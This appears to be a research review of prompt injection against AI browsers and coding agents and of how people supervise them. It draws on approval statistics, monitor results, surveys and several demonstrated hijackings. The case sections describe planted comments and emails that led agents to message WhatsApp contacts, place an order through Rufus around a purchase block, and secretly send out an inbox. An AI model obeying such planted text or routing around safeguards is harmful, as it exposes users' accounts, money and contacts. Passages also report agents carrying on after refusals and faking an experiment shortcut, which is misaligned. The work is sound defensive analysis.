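Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one Fenwick K2 kettle from a specific shop for no more than $50. With full access, the agent can use every site where the user is logged in. With minimal access, it can view products on the shop's site, add items to the cart and place one order of up to $50, shipped to the saved address. A customer review on the kettle's page contains a prompt injection.

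| What the injection tries to make the agent do | Full access | Minimal grant |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's email and send it out | Possible | Blocked, because email is outside the grant |
| Change the delivery address | Possible | Blocked, because the grant does not include that operation |
| Buy a $400 coffee machine | Possible | Blocked by the price limit |
| Place a second order for $49 | Possible | Blocked, because the grant allows one order |
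| Buy a different kettle for $45 | Possible | Possible, unless the grant names the product |
| Choose an unreliable seller of the right kettle | Possible | Possible |
| Tell the user that the kettle needs an expensive warranty | Possible | Possible |

The grant reduces the risk from an attack on the user's whole online life to a bad purchase of up to $50. The user also no longer needs to watch for the agent opening the inbox, and can concentrate on the product, the seller and the final answer.

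Meng and colleagues point out that a grant limited to $50 per order would still allow two orders of $49, so their system can also count orders. The price limit also depends on an accurate total. If the order request contains only product numbers, the software must read the total from the page, and Zingrillo and colleagues warn that COBRA may not reliably distinguish the shop's price from one planted in an advertisement or review.

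The minimal grant will also block some legitimate purchases. If delivery brings the price to $52, or only another shop has the kettle in stock, the agent has to stop and ask. That question is easier to answer than most confirmation prompts, because the user already knows why the agent has stopped and what they would risk by granting the extra permission.

### Who writes the limits

Someone has to decide what the agent may reach for each task, such as the cart but not the address book when it buys a kettle. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that systems such as ceLLMate depend on correct policies and place a burden on web developers. If a policy is too broad, an attacker can misuse access that the task didn't need, and nobody may notice the mistake because the agent still completes its harmless tasks.

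Meng and colleagues reply that developers already write similar rules for their sites and have good reason to protect their customers. Zingrillo and colleagues are less confident, because some sites earn money from showing advertisements to human visitors, or may not want to expose their operations to agents. Software can draft the lists of operations by exploring a site, but in their tests an unrevised draft contained everything the task needed in only about 70% of cases. A person would have to correct the draft and keep it up to date.

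Users could write their own rules, but Yan's participants who did so blocked less overreach than people who approved every action. ceLLMate requires less of users, because a model selects from policies that experts have written. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't cause it to choose a broader policy. The three models that Meng and colleagues tested picked exactly the right policies in at least 94% of tasks in every category. If every error had been too broad, the agent would have had excess permissions in at most about one task in 17, and these would have helped an attacker only if the attack needed those particular permissions.

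The models did worse when they also had to fill in amounts and other details. For shopping tasks, they got both the policies and the details right in 26 to 31 of 32 cases. The test requests were also clearer than many real ones, because the researchers had rewritten them to include realistic constraints and name the site. Their system refuses access when a request names no site, so a request to "buy a coffee maker" fails until the user names one.

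Refusing vague requests is safer than guessing, but it gives people a reason to grant permissions that are too broad. A user whose agent stops because a $2 delivery charge exceeds its spending limit may raise the limit to $500 to avoid another interruption. Meng and colleagues ask the user to confirm the policies before each run. A user who has confirmed dozens of sensible grants may not read the next one. None of these tests measured how people adjust their limits over weeks of use.

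## How people supervise agents in everyday use

A company that runs an agent can see how its users' habits change over months, which cannot be seen in a one-hour experiment. Anthropic has published data on this for Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Like a browsing agent, Claude Code works step by step, pauses for confirmation, and lets the user interrupt it at any time.

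### How often people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked before it changed a file or ran a command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). The refusal rate therefore more than halved between the two posts. Users may have become more careless, but a change in who used the product or in which actions triggered a prompt could also explain the drop.

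Neither rate covers actions that no longer trigger a prompt. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Some of these people may have had good reason. For example, an agent's mistakes do little harm if it works on a disposable copy of a project.

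On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its paid individual and team plans. In this mode an automated monitor, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It returns the decisions to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic cites the high approval rate as part of its case for the change, so it has an interest in interpreting that rate as a sign that people approve actions without checking them.

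### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose three people each answer 1,000 prompts and refuse 30 of them. All three approve 97%, but their supervision could differ as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Requests that deserved refusal | Of these, refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, risky agent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
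| Careless user, risky agent | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Careful user, reliable agent | 1 | 1 | 29 |

To tell these users apart, a researcher would need to know how many requests each user should have refused and how many of those they did refuse. Separate refusal rates for risky and routine actions would also help, as would response times.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to push back. They reject only 3% of permission requests, but this gap doesn't measure carelessness, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another design and rarely have a reason to object to a request to run some tests.

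A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, and missed six that they refused.

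If the testers refused harmless requests about as often as ordinary users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous request as a harmless one, so their choices would not have been entirely random. They were still far less reliable than the people in Yan's experiment, who refused about 60% of overreaching actions when every action needed their approval. Yan's participants judged purchases and private messages, which are easier to understand than commands, and they saw overreaching actions far more often.

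The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, consistent with the research on habituation. Even the early rate is below the 20% assumed for an exhausted reviewer in Turan's capacity model. The decline is less certain than the overall rate, because the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

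Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so developers doing risky work may have kept manual approval on.

In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The testers' results suggest that few people keep that up for long. The first version of the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

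### From approving each step to stepping in

People may also stop approving every step because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does before it next stops), compared with 5% for new users.

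According to Anthropic, newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In its view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action. That would be a sensible use of limited attention. An interruption is also better evidence than an approval that the user is paying attention, because the easiest thing to do while an agent runs is nothing.

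The Decoder read the same figures less favourably, concluding that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Even at 9%, people do not interrupt more than nine in ten turns. Turns without approval stops may also contain more actions, so the chance that a user interrupts any particular action could have stayed the same or fallen. People who reach 750 sessions are heavy users, who may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

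For prompt injection, why users interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. These are all reasons to steer ordinary work. A user who steps in when the work goes badly has no cue to do so when a hijacked agent completes the task while leaking data.

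Agents also pause on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These pauses probably help more with vague requests than with injections, which can remove the agent's reason to ask.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, analyses Claude Code data from a software vendor's customers and reports that people do little during long runs. In 83% of the longest turns, the person was active for no more than 30% of the time. But the analysis ends a turn whenever the person does something, so long turns contain little human activity almost by definition. The data also can't distinguish a user stopping the agent from one adding information.

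### What developers say they do

Interviews are a better source than usage logs for learning what people were trying to achieve, because logs record clicks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identifies four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. They planned the work with it, often splitting the job into small pieces. They watched it work, then reviewed and tested the result.

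Most users never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at its activity only glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. When users found a mistake partway through, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers had less need to watch the agent during small tasks, because it finished quickly and they could check the output. Checking afterwards works better for code than for browsing, where the agent may have sent a message before the user checks.

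Some developers took shortcuts even in the later review. One approved every line of code destined for a larger system, but another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it. This is risky, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents stray, their reports resemble their plans more than their actions.

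All 17 participants used agents regularly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied a broader group for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could give more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share |
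|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| They check the result once it has finished | 52.3% |
| They let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

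The 69.2% doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, because someone can stop an agent occasionally without watching it routinely. It is harder to reconcile the nearly half of respondents who said they read requests carefully with the fewer than one in seven testers who refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups differ, but Salerno and colleagues themselves suspect that people under-report how careless they have become.

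The respondents say they look harder at risky requests. This is plausible and, if true, would make supervision better than it appears from an average approval rate. The extra scrutiny would help against attacks involving an obviously dangerous request, but not against those involving a routine one.

One interviewee refused several of the agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users sometimes approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline.

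### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. They judged that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A few had both problems.

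Approval prompts can be uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval can cause damage long after the user's reason for enabling it has passed. One user turned off an agent's file-deletion protection to let it remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues collected reports of failures and weaknesses, so the 105 reports don't show that review fails 36% of the time. A user who read a prompt, refused it and lost nothing would normally not appear, and neither would the many approvals that did no harm. More than two thirds of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers discuss software faults, so the sample over-represents people who know how to file a report and think it worth the trouble.

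The count also can't show whether automatic approval is more dangerous than prompts. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that begin with prompts switched off. But the two figures cover different products and periods, so their similarity doesn't show that automatic approval is safe either. To measure the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions ran in each mode and what the agents were doing in them.

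Hidden harm is the most likely to be missing from the reports. Among reports that revealed when the user found out, 83% described users who noticed at once. In 8%, the user remained unaware, and those cases came from security researchers, who were typically demonstrating a silent theft of passwords or keys. Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the 290 reports, but its share of the real damage could be considerably larger because victims can't report thefts they never notice.

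Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for less approval in advance and giving them more chances to undo what an agent does. Their file system holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together, and interrupts the user only when the agent tries to access something sensitive. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer decisions from the user and matched the usual success rate. An AI browser could hold drafts for review in the same way.

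### Responsibility without the means

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that developers currently ask too much of users by relying on them as the safeguard. They cite OpenAI's assurance, when it launched ChatGPT's agent mode, that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission and the user can interrupt.

Passi and Singh reply that people can intervene effectively only if they also know what the system can do and how it fails, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Developers tend to provide a means of intervening, such as a pause button, because it is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. If something goes wrong, the user takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

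In a biology laboratory's tests of agents, one agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, and its answer happened to fall within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. They had expert knowledge, the agent's records and time to study them, which is much more than someone has when an AI browser asks for permission during a task.

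Passi and Singh want developers to show users the few signs that matter at each moment and to let them trace an answer back to the steps that produced it. Organisations that deploy agents should give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop a run. The laboratory cases explain why these measures would help but don't test whether they do. Passi also co-wrote the study of the 17 developers, so the two works don't support the argument independently.

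The argument has a limit, because the user knows some things the developer can't. OpenAI can't know whether a customer meant to pay a particular joiner, so no design can remove the user from that decision. But the developer decides whether the user sees the account number and where it came from.

Anthropic's case for having people step in selectively depends on the same conditions. Both sides accept that people don't need to approve every action. They disagree about whether users who have stopped doing so will find out in time that they are needed. Interruption rates don't settle this, because they leave out the times when someone should have interrupted and didn't.

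### What coding data leave open about AI browsers

People may supervise an AI browser better than a coding agent in some respects. Most people understand a purchase or a message better than a shell command. A browsing agent that asks for approval only before final steps, as the instructions for OpenAI's Operator required, also interrupts people less often, which should slow approval fatigue.

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, about half of them in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Mistakes in a browser are often harder to undo. People who are used to letting an agent work and fixing its mistakes afterwards may do the same with payments and emails, where this is much less safe.

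Browsing can also remove the decision that people take most seriously, which is whether to give an agent access to their personal information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. But if a user is already logged in to email, an agent working in that browser may have access from the start, without showing a prompt that the user could refuse.

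Anthropic's August post also reports a test by Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each, some of them in a browser. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the prompts and the monitor both off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves resisted almost all of the attacks, which the testers had developed against an older Claude model. The test involved no users, so it doesn't show how a person would have responded to the attacks that succeeded.

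Coding data can't show how often people refuse a browsing agent's request to pay someone or send a message, how many people leave their accounts logged in between tasks, or what people do while watch mode keeps them on the page. An operator could count all of these from its own logs, but not the hijackings that users approved without noticing, because those approvals look like any others in the log. To estimate those hijackings, the operator would have to plant harmless test requests in the everyday work of users who had agreed to take part.

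## Reported hijackings and what a person could have seen

A published account of a hijacking covers only one attack, but it often has enough detail to assess what a person at the screen could have noticed. Most of the detailed accounts are demonstrations by researchers or developers. Nobody tested them on unsuspecting users, so any claim about what a real user would have caught is a judgement based on what the screen showed.

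### A newsletter sign-up that messaged the user's contacts

At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026, the security company Zenity presented attacks on AI browsers and browser extensions made by five companies. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on ChatGPT Atlas. Zenity sells a security platform for AI agents, so it gains from publicity about their weaknesses, but its report is the best source on these attacks because it describes what appeared on the screen at each stage.

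In the first attack, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from a post on the social network X. An attacker had planted a comment under the post. Atlas followed the comment to the attacker's website, then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in. It read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread.

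The attacker's website looked like a genuine sign-up page, so few people would have objected to it. Opening WhatsApp was more suspicious, although some users might have assumed that the newsletter was sending them a code there. Once the agent began writing to the user's contacts, there was no innocent explanation. If it sent the messages one at a time, even a user who noticed late could have stopped it before it had messaged every contact.

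Atlas also displayed a warning of sorts, a coloured ribbon that appeared while the agent worked. In an early attempt, the ribbon turned from blue to red at WhatsApp Web and the agent halted without any message. In the successful attack, the ribbon stayed red while the agent sent the messages. Atlas had therefore classified the site as sensitive, but a user would have had to know what the red meant. A line of text naming WhatsApp and giving the number of recipients would have been far more useful.

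The hijacked agent sent the message without asking for confirmation. Atlas's standing instructions required the model to ask before it sent a message, and it did ask when the researchers requested a message directly.

### An order that one safeguard stopped

The second attack began with the same kind of request. Atlas went to Amazon, filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's without resistance, but stopped at the final purchase button. Zenity's researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this point and never succeeded. They attribute the block to a limit in Atlas's code, whereas the safeguards that failed in the WhatsApp attack all depended on judging whether something looked dangerous.

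The purchase still went through. Atlas sent the order request to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which treated it as coming from the customer.

Atlas's limit applied to a button, but the harm came from the order, which could be placed in more than one way. Checking the browser's network requests, as ceLLMate does, might not have been enough either. The browser would have sent only a chat message to Rufus, and Amazon's systems would then have placed the order, so a policy would have had to cover Rufus as well. A check by Amazon at the moment of ordering would have applied however the order was placed. Hossen's test service similarly rejected unauthorized approvals no matter how thoroughly the page had fooled the agent.

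A person watching could have seen more signs of this attack than of the WhatsApp attack, because signing up for a newsletter doesn't require a shop, a cart or a new delivery address. The attack would have been much harder to spot if the user had asked Atlas to buy a tablet, since only the address would have been wrong.

Someone who checked afterwards could have been misled about what to cancel, because Rufus showed an Xbox arriving on Monday when the order was for a tablet. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports instead that Atlas ordered something inexpensive and then got Rufus to swap it for an Xbox. Zenity Labs describes no swap and treats the mention of an Xbox as Rufus's mistake.

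### Conflicting accounts of which browser did best

The press also disagreed about which product was best protected. SC Media wrote that only Chrome with Gemini did well. Zenity could not make it tamper with local files, and Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw Zenity reported. Gulf News and The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts* ranked Atlas first. Zenity Labs' original account supports them, calling Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested".

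These accounts may differ because Zenity Labs was describing the restrictions OpenAI had built into Atlas, while SC Media was describing how the attacks turned out and how the companies responded. Neither is a safety ranking. Even in Chrome, according to SC Media, the researchers made Gemini delete servers that a user was renting from Amazon, and in the University of Washington's separate tests, a theft was completed only in Atlas.

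Zenity and OpenAI also disagree about whether the flaws were fixed. Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged them on 17 February. The talk took place almost seven months after the report and four days before Atlas was due to shut down. Zenity Labs says there is no patch because the weakness comes from what an AI browser is meant to do, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the flaws as unpatched in August. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that an update earlier in the year had addressed the issue and that the same protections extend to the new ChatGPT app. Both sides could be right if the update stops these two attacks but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

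### A prompt that might have saved a job

The resignation letter in OpenAI's December 2025 demonstration is harder to spot, because the user had asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent therefore had a reason to be in the mailbox. The Decoder notes that the planted text can be below an email's signature, so a user who had opened the message might not have read that far.

OpenAI's description doesn't mention the confirmation prompt that its agents are meant to show before sending an email. A prompt that showed the recipient and the text would probably have stopped the resignation letter, since very few people would approve one by accident. A prompt that only asked for permission to send an email might have alerted an attentive user, because setting up an out-of-office reply doesn't involve emailing anyone, but a user in a hurry could easily have approved it as part of the task.

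Particle News reports that after OpenAI updated Atlas, the agent detected the planted email and flagged it to the user. The user could then see that somebody else wrote the instruction, which they had not known before. This is a weak test of the update, though, because OpenAI had already found this attack before releasing the update.

### A leak with nothing to see

Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, gave a watching user almost nothing to notice. SecurityWeek describes a user who asks Claude to summarize their latest emails, one of which contains instructions that a human reader can't see. Claude follows them and runs code that reads the inbox in the background and sends its contents to the attacker's server. The attacker could also silently gain access to every file in the user's Google Drive.

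The user asked the agent to read email, and it appeared to do so. There was almost no chance that a sign of the hijacking would appear, however closely the user watched.

Notebookcheck reports that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks for permission before acting. Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and SecurityWeek says they were classified as "informative".

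Another attack on the same extension was easier to detect. The attacker requested a sign-in or password reset for the user's Slack or X account, and the agent waited for the verification code in Gmail and passed it on, as the Comet agent did in the Reddit case. Even without watching the agent, a user who saw an email with a code they never requested would have reason to secure the account, although the attacker might take it over first.

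### Too fast to stop, or harmful only later

Some attacks leave even an attentive user too little time to react. SC Media reports that in a demonstration at Black Hat, a malicious calendar invitation received by Comet led to the takeover of an entire PC in about five seconds. A person would need most of that time just to work out that something was wrong. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw, which depended on Comet's access to files on the computer.

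In a related attack, a meeting invitation that looked real led Comet to the user's unlocked 1Password extension. Notebookcheck reports that the attacker took all the stored passwords and locked the user out. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) had covered Zenity's findings on Comet in March. The user's best chance to prevent the theft was to lock the password manager before the run.

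Other attacks do no harm until the run is over. Fortune described a demonstration from Atlas's first days in which the agent clicked a button on a web page that covertly replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. If the user later pasted and opened the link, they could land on a page built to steal their login details. The run would have looked normal. The user could still have noticed an unfamiliar address when pasting, but by then the agent's safeguards no longer applied.

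A malicious website can distort an agent's later answers by adding false entries to the browsing history. According to SC Media, all the AI browsers Zenity tested were susceptible to a website that filled the history with pages the user had never chosen to visit, such as pornography or information about embarrassing illnesses. An agent asked to summarize the history would then describe interests the user doesn't have. The user would probably notice this on reading the summary because, unlike with most slanted answers, they already know the truth.

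### Where a person could have stepped in

The table sorts five of these cases by the kind of misbehaviour and the points at which a person can act. The entries are judgements, except for the reported events.

| Case | Kind of behaviour | Before the run | Watching | Confirmation prompt | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp messages | Foreign action | Use logged-out mode | Plausible once WhatsApp opened | The agent did not ask | Warn the contacts |
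| Amazon order | Foreign action | Use logged-out mode | Plausible at the shop, cart or new address | A block held at the purchase button, but Rufus placed the order | Cancel before dispatch |
| Resignation letter | Wrong detail | Allow the agent to draft but not send | Only by reading the letter in time | Likely to work if it showed the recipient and text | Explain to the chief executive |
| Inbox leak | Hidden transfer | Keep the agent out of email | Very unlikely | The mode that asks first did not stop it | Limit further damage, but the emails are gone |
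| False browsing history | Slanted answer | Withhold the browsing history | Unlikely while the site adds the entries | No action to approve | Plausible on reading the summary |

A watching user could plausibly have stopped the two actions unrelated to the task, and might have stopped the letter. For both Atlas attacks, this assumes the user was watching during a newsletter sign-up.

A useful limit is one that the user could have chosen without foreseeing the attack. Logged-out mode qualifies in the newsletter case. Signing up for a newsletter normally requires an email address but no access to other accounts, so a user who followed OpenAI's advice to avoid logins wherever possible would have protected their WhatsApp and Amazon accounts without anticipating an attack on either. Logged-out mode would not have helped with the inbox leak, because the browser needs access to a user's email to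 summarize it.

### What people have planted on the open web

To find real attempts at prompt injection, as opposed to demonstrations, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. It published the results in April 2026. Software first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless, many of them in articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then judged whether the text was out of place on its page, and people reviewed what remained.

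Google sorted most of what it found into six groups.

| Aim of the planted text | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Prank | Many examples, such as a request to change the assistant's tone |
| Guidance for summaries | Site owners asking assistants to add relevant context |
| Promotion | Businesses trying to have assistants recommend them, sometimes with text that appeared to come from an automated tool |
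| Keeping agents away | Requests not to read the site, and one page meant to trap an agent in endless text |
| Data theft | A small number, less sophisticated than published research attacks |
| Destruction | Several sites with commands to damage the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed |

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Both Atlas attacks began with a comment on X, and the resignation and inbox attacks began with emails, so this search would have missed all four.

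*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's monitoring of malicious websites. It reports more serious aims, including making unauthorized payments, leaking sensitive information and destroying databases, and counts 22 techniques for constructing the planted text. One page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve the advertisement.

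Another page impersonated a betting site and included text instructing AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. The text was visible in the footer, where a visitor could have read it but probably wouldn't have. If an agent had followed it, the user would have received a confident recommendation and seen no unusual action. A third site tried to get an agent to sign its user up for a paid plan through a Google login. That would have been easier to notice, since most tasks don't involve a login page or a subscription.

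Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon, but its evidence supports this only as a claim about attempts. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which injections succeed. A page with instructions for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if every agent ignores them. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the scam advertisement had worked against a deployed ad-checking agent.

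The two surveys differ more in tone than in evidence. Google saw mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners, while Unit 42 looked at malicious sites and found people with criminal aims. Neither presents these pages as evidence that users suffered losses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also reports planted instructions on the web, but found that models complied with them only to a limited extent, up to 8% for smaller models.

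### From planted pages to hijacked runs

A count of planted pages says little about the danger to a user until it is combined with how many pages an agent reads and how often it obeys. If an agent reads *n* pages in a run, a share *q* of them contain a malicious injection, and the agent follows a share *s* of those it meets, then the chance that a run is hijacked is roughly

$$p \approx n \times q \times s$$

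as long as the result is small. The earlier calculations assumed that one run in 10,000 is hijacked. For an agent that reads 20 pages per run and follows 8% of injections, that rate would require about one malicious page in 16,000. An agent that follows only 0.21%, the failure rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, would have to meet one in about 420.

One page in 420 seems very high for ordinary browsing. If it is too high, hijackings of the most resistant agents are rarer than one run in 10,000, and an even larger share of the alarms about them would be false. The estimate could also be too low, because attackers can choose where to put their text, such as under a popular post or in an email to the user, and can keep trying.

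None of the surveys gives *q* for the pages that agents actually read. The *BrowseSafe++* collection comes closest, because a deployed browsing agent encountered its injections. Dividing the number of these injections by the total number of pages the agent read would give a rough minimum for *q*.

### What a list of cases leaves out

Researchers publish the attacks that work. Zenity identified more than 20 security issues across the five companies' products, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts failed or how often the successful attacks would work again. The same limits apply to a finding that Mascellino (2026) reported in June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. LayerX, another security company, tricked AI browsers including Atlas and Comet into giving up login details. The list of such reports is growing, perhaps because more researchers are looking, there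 are more products to test or the products are weaker.

Demonstrations also tend to feature attacks that an audience can see, such as spamming a contact list, rather than ones like a biased hotel recommendation. Yet three of Google's six groups (pranks, guidance and promotion) consist of attempts to change what the assistant tells its user. The published cases may therefore make hijackings look easier to spot than they usually are.

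Reports from real victims would skew the record in a similar way, because some attacks are easier to notice than others. Friends who receive a strange WhatsApp message are likely to complain, and the charge for a parcel sent to the wrong address shows up on a card statement. But if an attacker copies someone's inbox, that person may never find out.

Even deciding what to count is difficult. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that sorts news reports into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classed an early Atlas flaw as a hazard because the article specified no actual harm. But OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) treats the WhatsApp messages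 in Zenity's demonstration as harm to users. A count of the monitor's incidents would therefore include a researcher's proof of concept alongside attacks on the public.

Developers can count hijackings more easily because they can search their own systems. OpenAI says that it looks for attacks across its products and feeds what it finds into its defences. When asked in December 2025 whether those defences had measurably reduced successful injections, its spokesperson declined to say, according to Tech Digest.
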